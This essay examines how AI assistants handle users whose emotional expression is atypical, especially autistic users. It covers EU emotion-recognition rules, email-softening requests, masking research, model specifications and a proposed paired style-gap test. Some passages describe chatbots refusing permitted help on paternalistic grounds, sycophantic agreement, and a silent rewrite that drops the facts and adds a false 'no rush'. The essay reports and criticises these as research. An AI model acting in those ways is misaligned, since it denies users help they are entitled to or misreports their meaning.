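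The duty to tell people about emotion recognition was not postponed in the same way and has applied since August 2, 2026. Organisations that use it must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than the first exposure and in an accessible form. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that the duty applies even if the software analyses a recording later. The notice doesn't have to explain why the organisation is using the system, and giving it does not make an unlawful use lawful. Some law enforcement uses are exempt from the duty.

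| Situation | Rule under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| An employer or school infers emotion from face, voice or typing rhythm | Banned, with narrow medical and safety exceptions | February 2025 |
| A company infers a customer's emotion from their voice | It must tell the customer | August 2, 2026 |
| The same company and customer | High-risk duties | December 2, 2027 |
| A chatbot infers emotion only from what a user writes | Outside the emotion recognition rules | – |

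These rules require the company to tell the bereaved customer when software assesses the emotion in their voice on a call, but not when a model estimates their distress from the same two sentences typed out.

The same gap affects workers. This ban may stop an employer from scoring an autistic employee's voice for anger, but it doesn't stop the employer from scanning their emails for it, even though readers often mistake blunt writing for hostility. Other rules may still apply, since software that monitors or evaluates staff can be high-risk whatever data it uses, and data protection law covers personal information in text. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, after finding that the bank had broken data protection rules for both customers and employees.

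## Should an AI help a user appear more typical?

Readers often mistake blunt writing for hostility, so some autistic people ask chatbots to soften what they write. Suppose an autistic worker drafts this email to a colleague: "Sam, you said you would send the sales figures on Monday. It is Thursday. I can't finish the report without them. Send them today." The worker pastes it into a chatbot and asks, "Can you make this sound friendly?"

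Helping a worker appear more typical might prevent a quarrel. It might also help them mask, or hide how they naturally express themselves, and some autistic people who have used chatbots this way regret it.

### How autistic people use this help

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, studied posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr in which people who identified themselves as autistic discussed ChatGPT. The researchers filtered 6,013 posts down to 3,984 relevant ones, then removed by hand any that were about other people's experiences. Users said ChatGPT softened their drafts and explained what other people's vague messages might mean. Some also used it to calm down. One, overwhelmed at a public pool, asked it for help and reported that it worked. Another found it refreshing not to have to mask with an AI, which wouldn't take offence at a matter-of-fact reply.

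One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had written three times in a week, had heard only a vague "later", and now had furious users waiting. In the part of ChatGPT's version that they quoted, the user calmly tells the colleague that the user's own segment is working correctly and that the colleague will need to take the lead. The quoted part is more diplomatic, but it leaves out the earlier messages and the furious users, which the colleague might need to know about.

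Another user eventually ran every email through ChatGPT and said it "felt like the ultimate masking", because algorithms were dealing with people on their behalf. Ma and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions. The posts they quote are mostly about self-diagnosis and ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people, so they are better evidence of sycophancy than of delusions. None of this shows how common each experience is, and the researchers couldn't verify anyone's diagnosis.

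Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, had 11 autistic adults ask two chatbots about communication problems at work. One was GPT-4 and the other was a graduate student posing as a chatbot. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, and on average they rated its helpfulness 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the student.

Participants thought both advisers were machines, so this doesn't show that autistic workers prefer machines to people. The student also wasn't an expert adviser. The student often asked follow-up questions before giving advice, which seven participants found off-putting, while GPT-4 guessed the context and answered at once. Four participants worried about those guesses. Five said they had nobody to rely on for this kind of help, so even flawed advice may have been better than what they had.

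A counsellor who coaches neurodivergent job-seekers then read the conversations. She thought some of GPT-4's advice was excellent, such as keeping written records of a conflict with a supervisor. But advice like "be approachable" assumed that the user knew what this meant and could do it comfortably, and GPT-4 tended to assume that difficult conversations would go well. She was just as wary of advice to embrace one's unique qualities, because some autistic people have got into trouble at work for doing that. Her objections therefore don't support a simple rule of encouraging conformity or self-expression.

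### What masking costs

Much of the evidence that masking (many researchers call it "camouflaging") is harmful comes from autistic people's own accounts. For *Putting on My Best Normal* (2017), Laura Hull and colleagues collected such accounts, many of which described exhaustion. *Autistic Adults' Experiences of Camouflaging and Its Perceived Impact on Mental Health* cites qualitative research in which people call masking stressful and anxiety-provoking. These accounts are good evidence of what masking feels like, but they can't establish how much of someone's depression or anxiety it causes.

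Surveys generally find that people who mask more have worse mental health. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* found this too, but masking added only a little to what autistic traits and age already predicted. Cage and Troxell-Whitman (2019), in *Understanding the Reasons, Contexts and Costs of Camouflaging for Autistic Adults*, surveyed 262 autistic people. Both those who masked heavily everywhere and those who masked in some settings but not others had poorer mental health. Someone who softens their emails at work and writes bluntly to friends belongs to the second group, although the survey didn't test that habit separately.

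Masking could cause distress, or anxious people could mask more. In *Camouflaging in autism*, van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025) surveyed 332 autistic adults twice, about two years apart, to find out which comes first. People who masked more at the start also had more mental health difficulties at that point, but their difficulties then fell slightly, while those of people who masked less rose slightly. The effect was tiny, adding less than one percentage point to the variation the researchers could explain. The result is therefore poor evidence that masking helps, but it is a reason to doubt that masking steadily makes people worse. All the participants were at least 30, so any harm may have happened earlier in their lives.

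Masking has benefits too. *The relationship between camouflaging and mental health* notes that some autistic adults credit it with helping them keep friends, find work and become more independent.

None of these studies measured what happens when a chatbot does the masking. Much of the exhaustion people describe comes from constantly monitoring themselves, and a chatbot could take over some of that work. But it might not relieve their feeling that colleagues would reject them as they really are, and it could make that feeling worse if colleagues respond warmly only to emails the chatbot wrote.

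### The argument from autonomy

The worker knows Sam, the office and their own history there, while the chatbot has seen only four sentences. The worker's job may also be at risk. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 315 autistic adults in which nearly a third said an employer had dismissed them. ("IDD" stands for intellectual and developmental disabilities.) If the chatbot refuses to soften the email, the worker still has to meet Sam's expectations, but without a tool that everyone else in the office can use. Refusing because the worker disclosed autism would be even worse, since a non-autistic colleague could get help with the same request.

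In *A Conceptual Analysis of Autistic Masking* (2021), Amy Pearson and Kieran Rose question how freely people choose to mask when they face stigma if they don't. That is a fair concern, but the choice still belongs to the person under pressure, and an AI that refuses to help takes away an option without removing the pressure. The autistic adults interviewed for *Toward understanding and enhancing self-determination* used masking to gain more control over their lives, even though they wanted a society in which they could stop.

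A better objection is that people may not notice what they are agreeing to. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write paragraphs about politics, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected their views. The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. They generally disliked the idea of AI altering how their opinions and emotions came across, yet readers' ratings showed that it had altered both. Warning a new group of writers about such changes made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text. Respecting the worker's choice therefore requires more than asking them to accept the AI's version.

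### The effect on everyone else

A tool that smooths every message could also raise the standard everyone has to meet. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, readers rated writers who had used AI as 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale. The AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike on most measures.

Small shifts like these could make a blunt email stand out more. Suppose office emails average 60 out of 100 for friendliness, with a standard deviation of 15, and the email to Sam scores 40. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one email in 11 is at least as blunt. If AI then raises the average to 65 and narrows the standard deviation to 12, only about one in 54 is at least as blunt as the same email.

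These numbers are made up, and nobody appears to have tested whether readers judge bluntness more harshly as it becomes rarer. Readers might instead stop valuing a friendly tone once anyone can produce it easily. Some might come to trust blunt writing as a sign that a person wrote it, although that would do little to help autistic people whose writing others already mistake for a machine's.

If the standard does rise, refusing to help autistic users would barely slow it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to help them write, and most of them aren't autistic. Their emails would keep getting friendlier, leaving the worker further below the average. The argument is stronger against an email program that softens every message by default, because one company's decision could change millions of emails whose writers never asked for it.

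Autonomy supports helping people who ask to sound more typical, and the effect on everyone else is mainly a reason not to change the tone of people who haven't asked, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Some conflict remains, because many reasonable requests could together still raise the standard for how typical people are expected to sound. A chatbot can reduce that effect by changing only as much of each message as the user wants.

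### Asked and unasked

Normalizing behaviour means treating typical expression as the correct standard and pushing a user towards it unasked. Softening the email to Sam doesn't fit this definition, because the worker asked for it. An AI that made the email warmer when the worker had asked for a spelling check would be normalizing.

It also matters who asks for the help. Curry and colleagues interviewed 11 caregivers and support professionals, who suggested discreet cues that would redirect a worker's behaviour in real time. A worker might choose such a tool, but an employer could also impose it and keep the data. Curry and colleagues argue that workers should control assistive technology, and that employers should state their expectations before judging anyone by them. If Sam's team required requests for data to include a deadline and a reason, the worker could follow that rule without guessing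 how friendly to sound.

Even when a user asks for help, as when a worker asks, "Is this email rude?", the chatbot can apply a norm they didn't ask for. Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, gave GPT-4o short dialogues in which one speaker was direct or literal, and asked who, if anyone, needed to improve their communication. In the 100 dialogues about bluntness, its answer was the direct speaker alone 77% of the time. That fell to 53% when the researchers disclosed in the prompt that one speaker was autistic and asked for a view informed by neurodiversity.

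Some of those criticisms may have been fair. In one dialogue, a speaker is thinking of taking up photography, and the other replies that their painting phase didn't last and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. The results for figurative language are harder to defend. GPT-4o blamed the speaker who took an idiom literally in 76% of dialogues, and almost never suggested that the other speaker could have been clearer. With the extra context, the figure fell to 1%, so the model could give a more balanced answer but didn't by default.

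Rewriting can also remove more of a person's style than they expect. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested a program that matches emails to their authors. It identified the right person among 20 about 71% of the time with original work emails, but only about 19% of the time after an AI had rewritten them to sound clearer and more professional. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's voice did not prevent most of this loss. The experiment tested only software, so a colleague who knows the writer might still recognise them. But asking a chatbot to "keep it sounding like me" may not be enough, and it is safer for the chatbot to change a couple of phrases than to rewrite the whole message.

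### Helping Sam understand

If the misunderstanding is mutual, as Milton argues, Sam could learn to read blunt emails differently. *NeuroBridge* describes a training tool for people in Sam's position. A non-autistic user chats with an AI character who is direct and literal. The user types a message, the tool offers three versions of it, and the user picks the one they think will work best. If they pick "Is there a way to speed this up?", the character may ask whether they want a yes or no, or a list of methods. The tool then explains the misunderstanding and suggests clearer wording. Other exercises cover idioms, ambiguous emojis, and replies that seem blunt but aren't meant to be rude.

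Three autistic students advised on the tool's design, and 12 neurotypical people, recruited at a university, tried it. The participants gave an average rating of 5.83 out of 7 to the statement that the tool helped them recognise differences in communication style. But the researchers didn't measure participants' understanding beforehand or watch them talk to autistic people afterwards, so it is unclear whether they learned anything lasting. After using the tool, one participant thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", a stereotype the tool was meant to counter.

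The exercise about bluntness was the least successful. Several participants didn't find the character's replies blunt, and the few complaints that the feedback felt like an attack or ignored the user's side all came from this exercise. Perhaps some readers tolerate directness better than a model predicts. But these participants knew they were learning about autistic communication, and Sam may not have that context.

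Ma and colleagues propose a more immediate way to help the reader by attaching a label explaining that the writer's directness is a sign of honesty, not aggression. The writer should decide whether to add one, because it could reveal a diagnosis. The label could also be false, since the worker may well be angry with Sam after waiting three days, and a chatbot that denies this anger has misread them in a new way. A line the worker writes themselves, such as "I keep emails short, so please don't read anything into the tone", avoids both problems, though Sam still has to believe it.

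### Three replies to the email request

A chatbot that rewrites silently might return: "Hi Sam! Hope you're having a great week. Just checking in on those sales figures whenever you get a chance. No rush at all!" The message is friendly, but it drops the deadline and the reason for it, and "no rush" is untrue. If Sam sends the figures next week, the worker may take the blame for a late report.

An AI might refuse by saying, "Your email is clear and honest. You shouldn't have to change how you write to please neurotypical people." The worker may agree and still have to deal with Sam. A developer who trained a chatbot only to improve on Gupta and Buryi's masking scores could end up with a chatbot that replies this way.

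In an explained rewrite, the chatbot keeps the content and tells the user what it changed. It could write, "Hi Sam, could you send me the sales figures today? I was expecting them on Monday, and I can't finish the report without them. Thanks," and then add, "I made the last line a question and added a greeting and thanks. Some people might read 'It is Thursday' as annoyed, though others wouldn't mind it. Your original is clear, so if you and Sam usually write like that, you could send it as it is."

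The explanation shows the worker how some readers may react without calling the original wrong. It also makes clear that the chatbot is guessing about Sam. There is a little evidence that people find such help useful. In *TwIPS* (2024), eight autistic people tried a prototype messaging app and said it helped them reflect on their writing.

Explanations also have drawbacks. Someone who sends 30 emails a day won't want a note about tone with each one, and repeated notes could teach them that their natural way of writing is always a problem. The worker should be able to say "just the rewrite, please" and have the chatbot remember it. The chatbot should still point out any change to the facts or the deadline, because the worker asked for a friendlier email and still needs the figures today.

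## What should an AI do in conversation, and how can that be tested?

Many neurodivergent users, like the worker who tells a chatbot "just the rewrite, please", want replies that suit how they communicate. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) analysed discussions in 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit. Members used language models for emotional support, learning, work and communicating with others. They complained that the replies were too neurotypical, and some reworked their prompts to get better ones.

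### What autistic adults want from a reply

Members of the same research group surveyed 200 autistic adults in the United States who experience negative self-talk, an inner voice of self-doubt or self-criticism. For their study, Carik, Izaac and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Support*, asked participants how useful various kinds of reply from a language model would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). These are some of the average ratings:

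| Feature of the reply | Rating |
|---|---|
| Factual tone | 3.59 |
| Friendly tone | 3.53 |
| Empathetic tone | 3.42 |
| A list of suggestions | 3.08 |
| A series of questions | 2.98 |
| Funny tone | 2.57 |
| Repeating or rephrasing the user's words | 2.54 |

A factual tone ranked first, but its lead over a friendly one was far too small to justify making chatbots cold to autistic users. Individual answers varied widely. One participant wrote, "It is a machine and it should sound like a machine," while another wanted comfort and reassurance. The low score for rephrasing is more useful to designers, because chatbots often start replies by repeating what the user said.

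Participants worried more about being misunderstood than about anything else on the list they were given, including misuse of their personal information. One feared that a misunderstanding could lead an AI to contact the authorities unnecessarily. Others didn't want to repeat themselves or receive generic encouragement.

Only 17% of participants used AI for mental health support, so most were imagining this kind of help. People who didn't use language models tended to rate the options lower, so the averages partly reflect how people feel about AI in general. Still, 67% said they would be willing to use AI for help with negative self-talk if they could tailor it to their preferences.

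Carik and colleagues also showed replies from ChatGPT and Claude to three practitioners who work with autistic people. The practitioners found many of the replies wordy and vague, and thought long lists of options could overwhelm someone in distress. An occupational therapist said that a distressed client who had to choose between kinds of help might answer, "I do not know, you tell me." This concern seems to conflict with the participants' preference for lists, but a list of two or three specific suggestions might satisfy both groups.

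### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave, sets a default tone closer to a colleague's than a close friend's. It calls for warmth without "therapy speak" and for help without condescension, over-explaining or diagnosing. OpenAI has updated the document since, most recently in August 2026. But the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, so the guidance on tone probably still applies.

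One of OpenAI's rules discourages personal comments that the user didn't ask for. In its example, a user on a video call is wearing traditional clothing and asks for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines they like, not choose one based on their clothes. The same reasoning would apply to a user with a still face or a flat voice.

To avoid paternalism, OpenAI makes as many of its rules as possible easy to override. The assistant can adjust its tone from cues in the conversation, without an instruction, so someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual greeting back. Only an explicit instruction can change its truthfulness, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

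Adjusting to a user's style is sensible for greetings, but riskier when the assistant treats style as evidence of feeling. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user whose father died last year writes that they are having a hard time and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The approved reply offers sympathy, suggests ways to grieve, and invites the user to talk more. In another, a user announces a law school acceptance with stretched-out words and three exclamation marks, and the approved reply matches their excitement.

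Both replies fit because both users have made their feelings fairly clear. The examples don't show what to do when a user's style doesn't reflect their feelings. A user who writes, "I got into law school. Which offer should I accept?" may be just as happy as the one who used exclamation marks. If a model learns to match only visible excitement, it will congratulate this user less warmly for the same achievement.

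Anthropic trains its models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make their own decisions, and to avoid flattery and unrequested lectures. These are good principles for talking to someone who expresses emotion atypically, but they leave Claude to judge how much weight to give the user's style of expression.

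### Cancelling the phone contract

A good starting point is to rely on what the user has said and asked for, and much less on their style. For the customer who wrote, "My father died on Tuesday. I need to cancel his phone contract," a poor reply would be, "I'm so sorry for your devastating loss. You must be in unimaginable pain right now. Grief has no timetable, so please be gentle with yourself. How are you coping?"

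This reply attributes to the customer a feeling they never mentioned, and it leaves the contract open. If the customer was estranged from their father, they must either correct the phone company's assistant or pretend it is right. A customer who is barely coping has to discuss their grief before getting any help.

A better reply would be, "I'm sorry about your father. I can close the account now, but that will delete his number and any saved voicemails. Do you want to keep either?" If the customer answers, "No. Just close it," the assistant should close the account and explain the final bill, without offering condolences again.

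The better reply is based on two things the customer stated, a death and a request, which are much firmer evidence than the absence of emotional words. Statements can mislead too, since people often say "I'm fine" out of politeness. When a calm message suggests danger, as with the user giving away their books, the assistant should ask about suicide even if the user says they feel all right.

The assistant also gets on with the request, which is probably what a grieving customer working through a list of chores wants. But it shouldn't act on a request that seems to be based on a mistake. If the contract includes a second phone that the customer's mother still uses, the assistant should mention this before disconnecting it.

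The customer also doesn't have to show any feeling to be treated well. If the company waives its cancellation fee after a death, it should do so because the father died, regardless of how sad the customer sounds. The assistant can still respond when a customer does show emotion. If this one answers, "Wait, his voice is on there," the assistant should stop the cancellation and explain how to save the recording. That is considerate whether the customer is in tears or simply wants a copy for the family.

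### When a question is worth asking

The question about voicemails is worth asking because the answer changes what the assistant should do. There is less reason to ask "How are you coping?", at least here, because the assistant would close the account the same way whatever the customer said.

A simple calculation makes this more precise. Suppose an assistant is choosing between two replies. Let p be the probability that the one it thinks more suitable is wrong, L the harm done if it is wrong, and c the cost to the user of answering a question. If the question would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

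p × L > c

Suppose that answering a question causes the customer 1 unit of annoyance, and there is a 5% chance that they want to keep the voicemails. Deleting those by mistake might do 100 units of harm, because nobody can recover them. The expected harm of not asking is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant is 30% likely to be wrong about whether the customer prefers a numbered list, but a mistake does only 2 units of harm, the expected harm of not asking is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. That is less than 1, so the assistant should choose a format without asking.

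An assistant can't measure these quantities in a real conversation, but comparing them shows why it should ask more readily before an irreversible step than about tone.

Questions may burden users, and those with atypical expression may have to answer the most. Most participants in Jang and colleagues' study disliked follow-up questions that came before any advice. But Carik and colleagues' participants rated a series of questions nearly as highly as a list of suggestions, so the problem may be how many questions an assistant asks and when.

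An assistant can reduce the burden on the user by first answering as much as it can, then asking one question at a time. The question should be plain. "Do you want to keep his number?" is easier to answer than "How would you like to move forward?", especially for someone who takes language literally. A yes-or-no question also helps a caller with dysarthria, because each extra sentence may take effort and risk another misunderstanding.

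If users often have to answer the same question, the assistant should remember the answer or the company should choose a better default, so that users don't have to keep explaining themselves.

### Good news in capitals

Suppose a user who has been getting help with a flat application writes, "THE LANDLORD SAID YES!!!! I'M SHAKING!!!! WHAT DO I DO FIRST". A poor reply would be "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed. Let's slow down and take a deep breath together. You don't have to face this alone."

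The assistant treated the capitals and shaking as signs of panic and ignored the news. A better reply would be, "Congratulations! I'd ask for the tenancy agreement and read it before paying anything. When do you move in?"

The user might answer, "THE FIRST!!!! THAT'S NINE DAYS AWAY AAAAAH". The assistant still doesn't need to work out how much of this is delight and how much alarm, because the user needs the same help either way. It could say, "That's soon! Check how much notice you have to give on your current place, then book a van." If the user had added that they couldn't afford the deposit, that statement would have been a reason to respond differently.

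Without the earlier conversation, the message "THEY CALLED BACK!!!!" might be ambiguous, since it could be about a job offer or a biopsy. Congratulating or comforting the user could be a mistake, but the AI can ask "What did they say?" in either case.

### When "How do you feel?" doesn't work

Relying on users' own words works less well for people with alexithymia. Several of Carik and colleagues' participants wanted AI to help them identify their feelings. One found it hard even to write a prompt, because that meant reflecting on their recent feelings.

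Suppose a user writes, "I keep snapping at my flatmate and I don't know why." If the assistant asks how they feel about the flatmate, the user may answer "fine", and the conversation will stall. The assistant could instead ask, "Did anything else change around the time this started?" The user might mention a new manager and say they now wake at four every morning. The assistant could then ask whether the snapping happens more on work days.

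If it does, the assistant might say, "Stress about work could explain this, and so could a lack of sleep. Does either fit? It's fine if you don't know." This gives the user two possibilities to check against their own experience without telling them what they feel. The user can also act on the answer without naming an emotion, by trying to sleep better or telling the flatmate that work has been difficult.

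Questions about the body may help too, such as whether the user's jaw is tight or their stomach hurts. But some people with alexithymia also have trouble noticing bodily signals, so these questions may fail for the same reason as "How do you feel?" Questions about events and behaviour may be easier to answer, because a person can usually report when they woke up or whether they ate lunch. Bodily symptoms can also have a physical cause, so an assistant shouldn't explain away a persistent stomach ache as anxiety.

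One practitioner whom Carik and colleagues interviewed asks clients to "draw" an emotion and describe its size and colour, to give them some distance from what they feel. An assistant could offer this exercise to someone who likes thinking in images, though a question about the colour of a feeling may baffle others. Her experience is a reason to try it, but the study didn't test whether it works with a chatbot.

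The assistant should be ready to stop asking questions. Someone who asked why they keep snapping at a flatmate may welcome a few, but they haven't agreed to have their inner life explored indefinitely. If two or three questions don't help explain why it happens, helping them apologise to the flatmate may be more useful.

### Adapting the form of a reply

When a user wants shorter sentences, literal wording or numbered steps, an assistant should provide them without assuming that the user is less capable. Suppose an autistic user asks how to prepare for a promotion interview. The assistant could list likely questions, explain what the interviewer wants to learn from each, and give a sample answer. If it suggested a less demanding job or left out the hardest questions because of the diagnosis, it would be expecting less of the user.

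To check whether disclosing autism changes the substance of a model's advice, developers could remove the formatting and compare the advice with what the model gives a user who hasn't disclosed autism. Wohn and colleagues found such differences in their audit, but a change in substance is right when it responds to something the user has said about themselves.

Users should be able to correct the assistant without an argument. If a user says, "Please skip the condolences," the assistant should skip them from then on. OpenAI advises one apology at most in a given context, which would help here, because a long apology for excessive sympathy would repeat the mistake.

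With the user's permission, the assistant could remember the correction in later conversations. The note should be narrow, such as "prefers short replies without condolences when dealing with admin", rather than a label like "autistic" or "unemotional". The user should be able to read, edit and delete it, since someone who doesn't want sympathy now may want it later. OpenAI says ChatGPT already lets users adjust its warmth and use of emoji. These settings don't require anyone to disclose a diagnosis, but a single warmth setting applies the same tone to a question about a phone contract and one about a funeral.

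### Deference and flattery

A chatbot that always accepts users' accounts of themselves might turn into one that agrees with everything, including their delusions.

Users are usually the best source on their own feelings, so an assistant should accept what they say about them unless it has strong evidence otherwise. It doesn't have the same reason to accept their claims about how other people should feel. If the worker who emailed Sam says, "I wasn't angry, and Sam has no reason to be upset," the assistant could reply, "I understand that you weren't angry. Sam may still have read 'Send them today' as an order."

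OpenAI's distinction between tone and truthfulness supports the same approach. Users can choose a blunt or gentle answer, but they shouldn't get different facts because of how they write. If an assistant tells one user "Your plan leaves you £200 short" and tells another with the same plan "You might want to double-check the budget", it has left the shortfall out of the second answer.

The hardest cases are those in which a person's feelings are themselves a warning sign, as in mania. If someone who hasn't slept for four days says they feel wonderful, the assistant can accept that they do, but it would be flattery to agree that this means they are well. It could say, "I believe you that you feel great. Four days without sleep can be a sign of something serious, so please contact a doctor today."

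### Training with the people concerned

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its own document, partly because training can't cover every situation and can teach unintended behaviour. So a developer who adds "don't infer feelings from style" to a list of principles can't assume that the model will comply. The training data also has to include examples of people for whom the usual inferences fail.

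One place to start is the labels. Suppose nine annotators read a blunt message and three of them think it is angry. Instead of keeping only the majority's answer, a developer could train the model to predict the share of annotators who saw anger. For this message, where the share is 3/9, the loss (the error that training tries to minimise) would be:

loss = −[(1/3) ln q + (2/3) ln(1 − q)]

Here q is the model's estimate of the probability that a reader will see anger. The loss is smallest when q is one-third, so the model learns that readers disagree. An assistant could use this estimate to warn a user that some people may read an email as angry. The developer should store the writer's own account of the message separately.

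Annotators also need context. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) gives an example of a sentence that is hard to classify as ableist on its own. The surrounding sentences show that its writer was referring to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Similarly, "Great, thanks" could be sincere or furious depending on what came before.

For preference training, developers could ask the person who wrote a message to choose between two replies, instead of asking a stranger to guess that person's preference. They could also include conversations in which a user corrects the assistant, and reward later replies that respect the correction. This would teach the model to learn a user's style from the conversation, which is safer than inferring it from a diagnosis.

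Developers should involve people with atypical expression before collecting labels, because they may object to a system's purpose as well as its errors. Rizvi reviewed research on robots for autistic people and found that most studies hadn't included autistic people in the design stage, and nearly a fifth hadn't included their perspectives at any stage. Only 13.9% used robots that don't resemble humans, even though earlier research had found that autistic children preferred them. Consulting autistic people at the start might have led to different robots.

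A survey of the general public is a poor substitute for consulting these groups directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed its Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. This is a reasonable way to learn what people in general want. But if autistic people were as common in a sample of 1,000 as they are estimated to be among young people in the United States (about 1 in 36), the sample would include only about 28 of them. It would include even fewer people with Moebius syndrome, quite possibly none. Developers need to recruit these groups deliberately and pay them for the work.

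### Measuring errors

General tests of whether models follow their makers' rules can miss a failure that affects only a few users. OpenAI has released a set of tests that covers as much of its Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. *SpecEval* tested models against their makers' published specifications, using other models as judges. Both approaches can show that a model breaks a rule, but their average results would not reveal that it does so mainly when a user writes flatly, unless the testers varied the users' writing style and reported the results for each style separately.

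Developers should therefore report error rates by group, with enough people in each group for the rates to mean something. The approximate 95% margin of error for an error rate p, measured in n independent conversations, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model misreads 10% of 30 conversations, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 20%. With 300 conversations, the margin is about 3 points. A company that tests 10,000 typical users and 30 people with dysarthria will know the error rate much less precisely for the second group.

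The groups should also reflect how people communicate, not only their diagnoses. A model could underestimate how upset autistic users are when they write tersely and overestimate it when they write in capitals, while its average results look fine. Developers could ask participants whether others usually think they are more or less upset than they really are, then report results for each answer.

AI judges are cheap and can help find obvious failures, but NDBench's two judges disagreed badly about whether replies were infantilizing. On that kind of question, the judgment of the people receiving the replies should decide. They will also disagree with one another, as the interviewees in the advice audit did. Developers should report this disagreement, because it may mean that the assistant needs a setting users can change rather than a single better default.

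### A small paired test

A paired test can isolate the effect of style by keeping the writer, the facts and the request the same. Researchers could recruit 60 adults who say that people often misread the emotion in their writing. Each would supply one real or realistic message to an assistant, written in their own style, and say what they wanted from the reply.

An editor would then write a second version in a more typical style. For the bereaved customer, it might be, "Hi, I'm afraid my father passed away on Tuesday. Could you please help me cancel his phone contract? Thank you." The new version must not add a feeling, a fact or a request, and the original writer would have to confirm this. Asking a model to produce the "autistic" versions would be easier, but then the test might measure the model's stereotypes about autistic writing.

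The researchers would send each version to the assistant in a new conversation, with memory turned off. The writer would see both replies in random order, without knowing which version had produced which, and answer two questions about each:

1. Does the reply do what you asked, or ask something it needs to know first?
2. Does it claim that you feel something you didn't say you felt?

A reply passes if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The second question refers to what the writer said, so people with alexithymia can answer it without identifying what they felt.

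The main measure is the style gap:

style gap = pass rate for typical versions − pass rate for writers' own versions

Suppose the results are as follows (these numbers are made up):

| | Typical version passes | Typical version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Own version passes | 38 | 4 |
| Own version fails | 13 | 5 |

The assistant passes on 51 of the 60 typical versions (85%) and 42 of the writers' own versions (70%), a style gap of 15 percentage points. The evidence about style comes from the 17 pairs in which only one version passed. The typical version passed in 13 of these and the writer's own in 4. If style made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 4.9%, according to an exact McNemar test, which compares paired results. This is suggestive evidence of a problem and a good reason to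 run a larger test.

The researchers should report the 17 mismatched pairs as well as the gap. If nine had favoured one version and eight the other, the gap would have been close to zero even though the assistant treated many users differently depending on their style. Some mismatches will be due to chance, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. To estimate how many, the researchers could send each writer's own version twice and have the writer judge the extra reply too. If the verdicts on identical messages differed in only six pairs, style could plausibly explain many of the other mismatches.

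An assistant could pass this test by being curt with everyone, so the researchers should also ask each writer which reply they would have preferred, and why. The reply "I can close the account" passes the test, but many bereaved customers would prefer one that also mentioned their father.

The test covers only the first reply, so it can't measure whether an assistant remembers a correction. Developers could extend it by having the writer object to something in the first reply, such as the condolences, and counting how many of the next ten replies respect the objection. They should keep some test messages out of training and replace them regularly, so that a better score reflects better treatment of new users rather than familiarity with the test.
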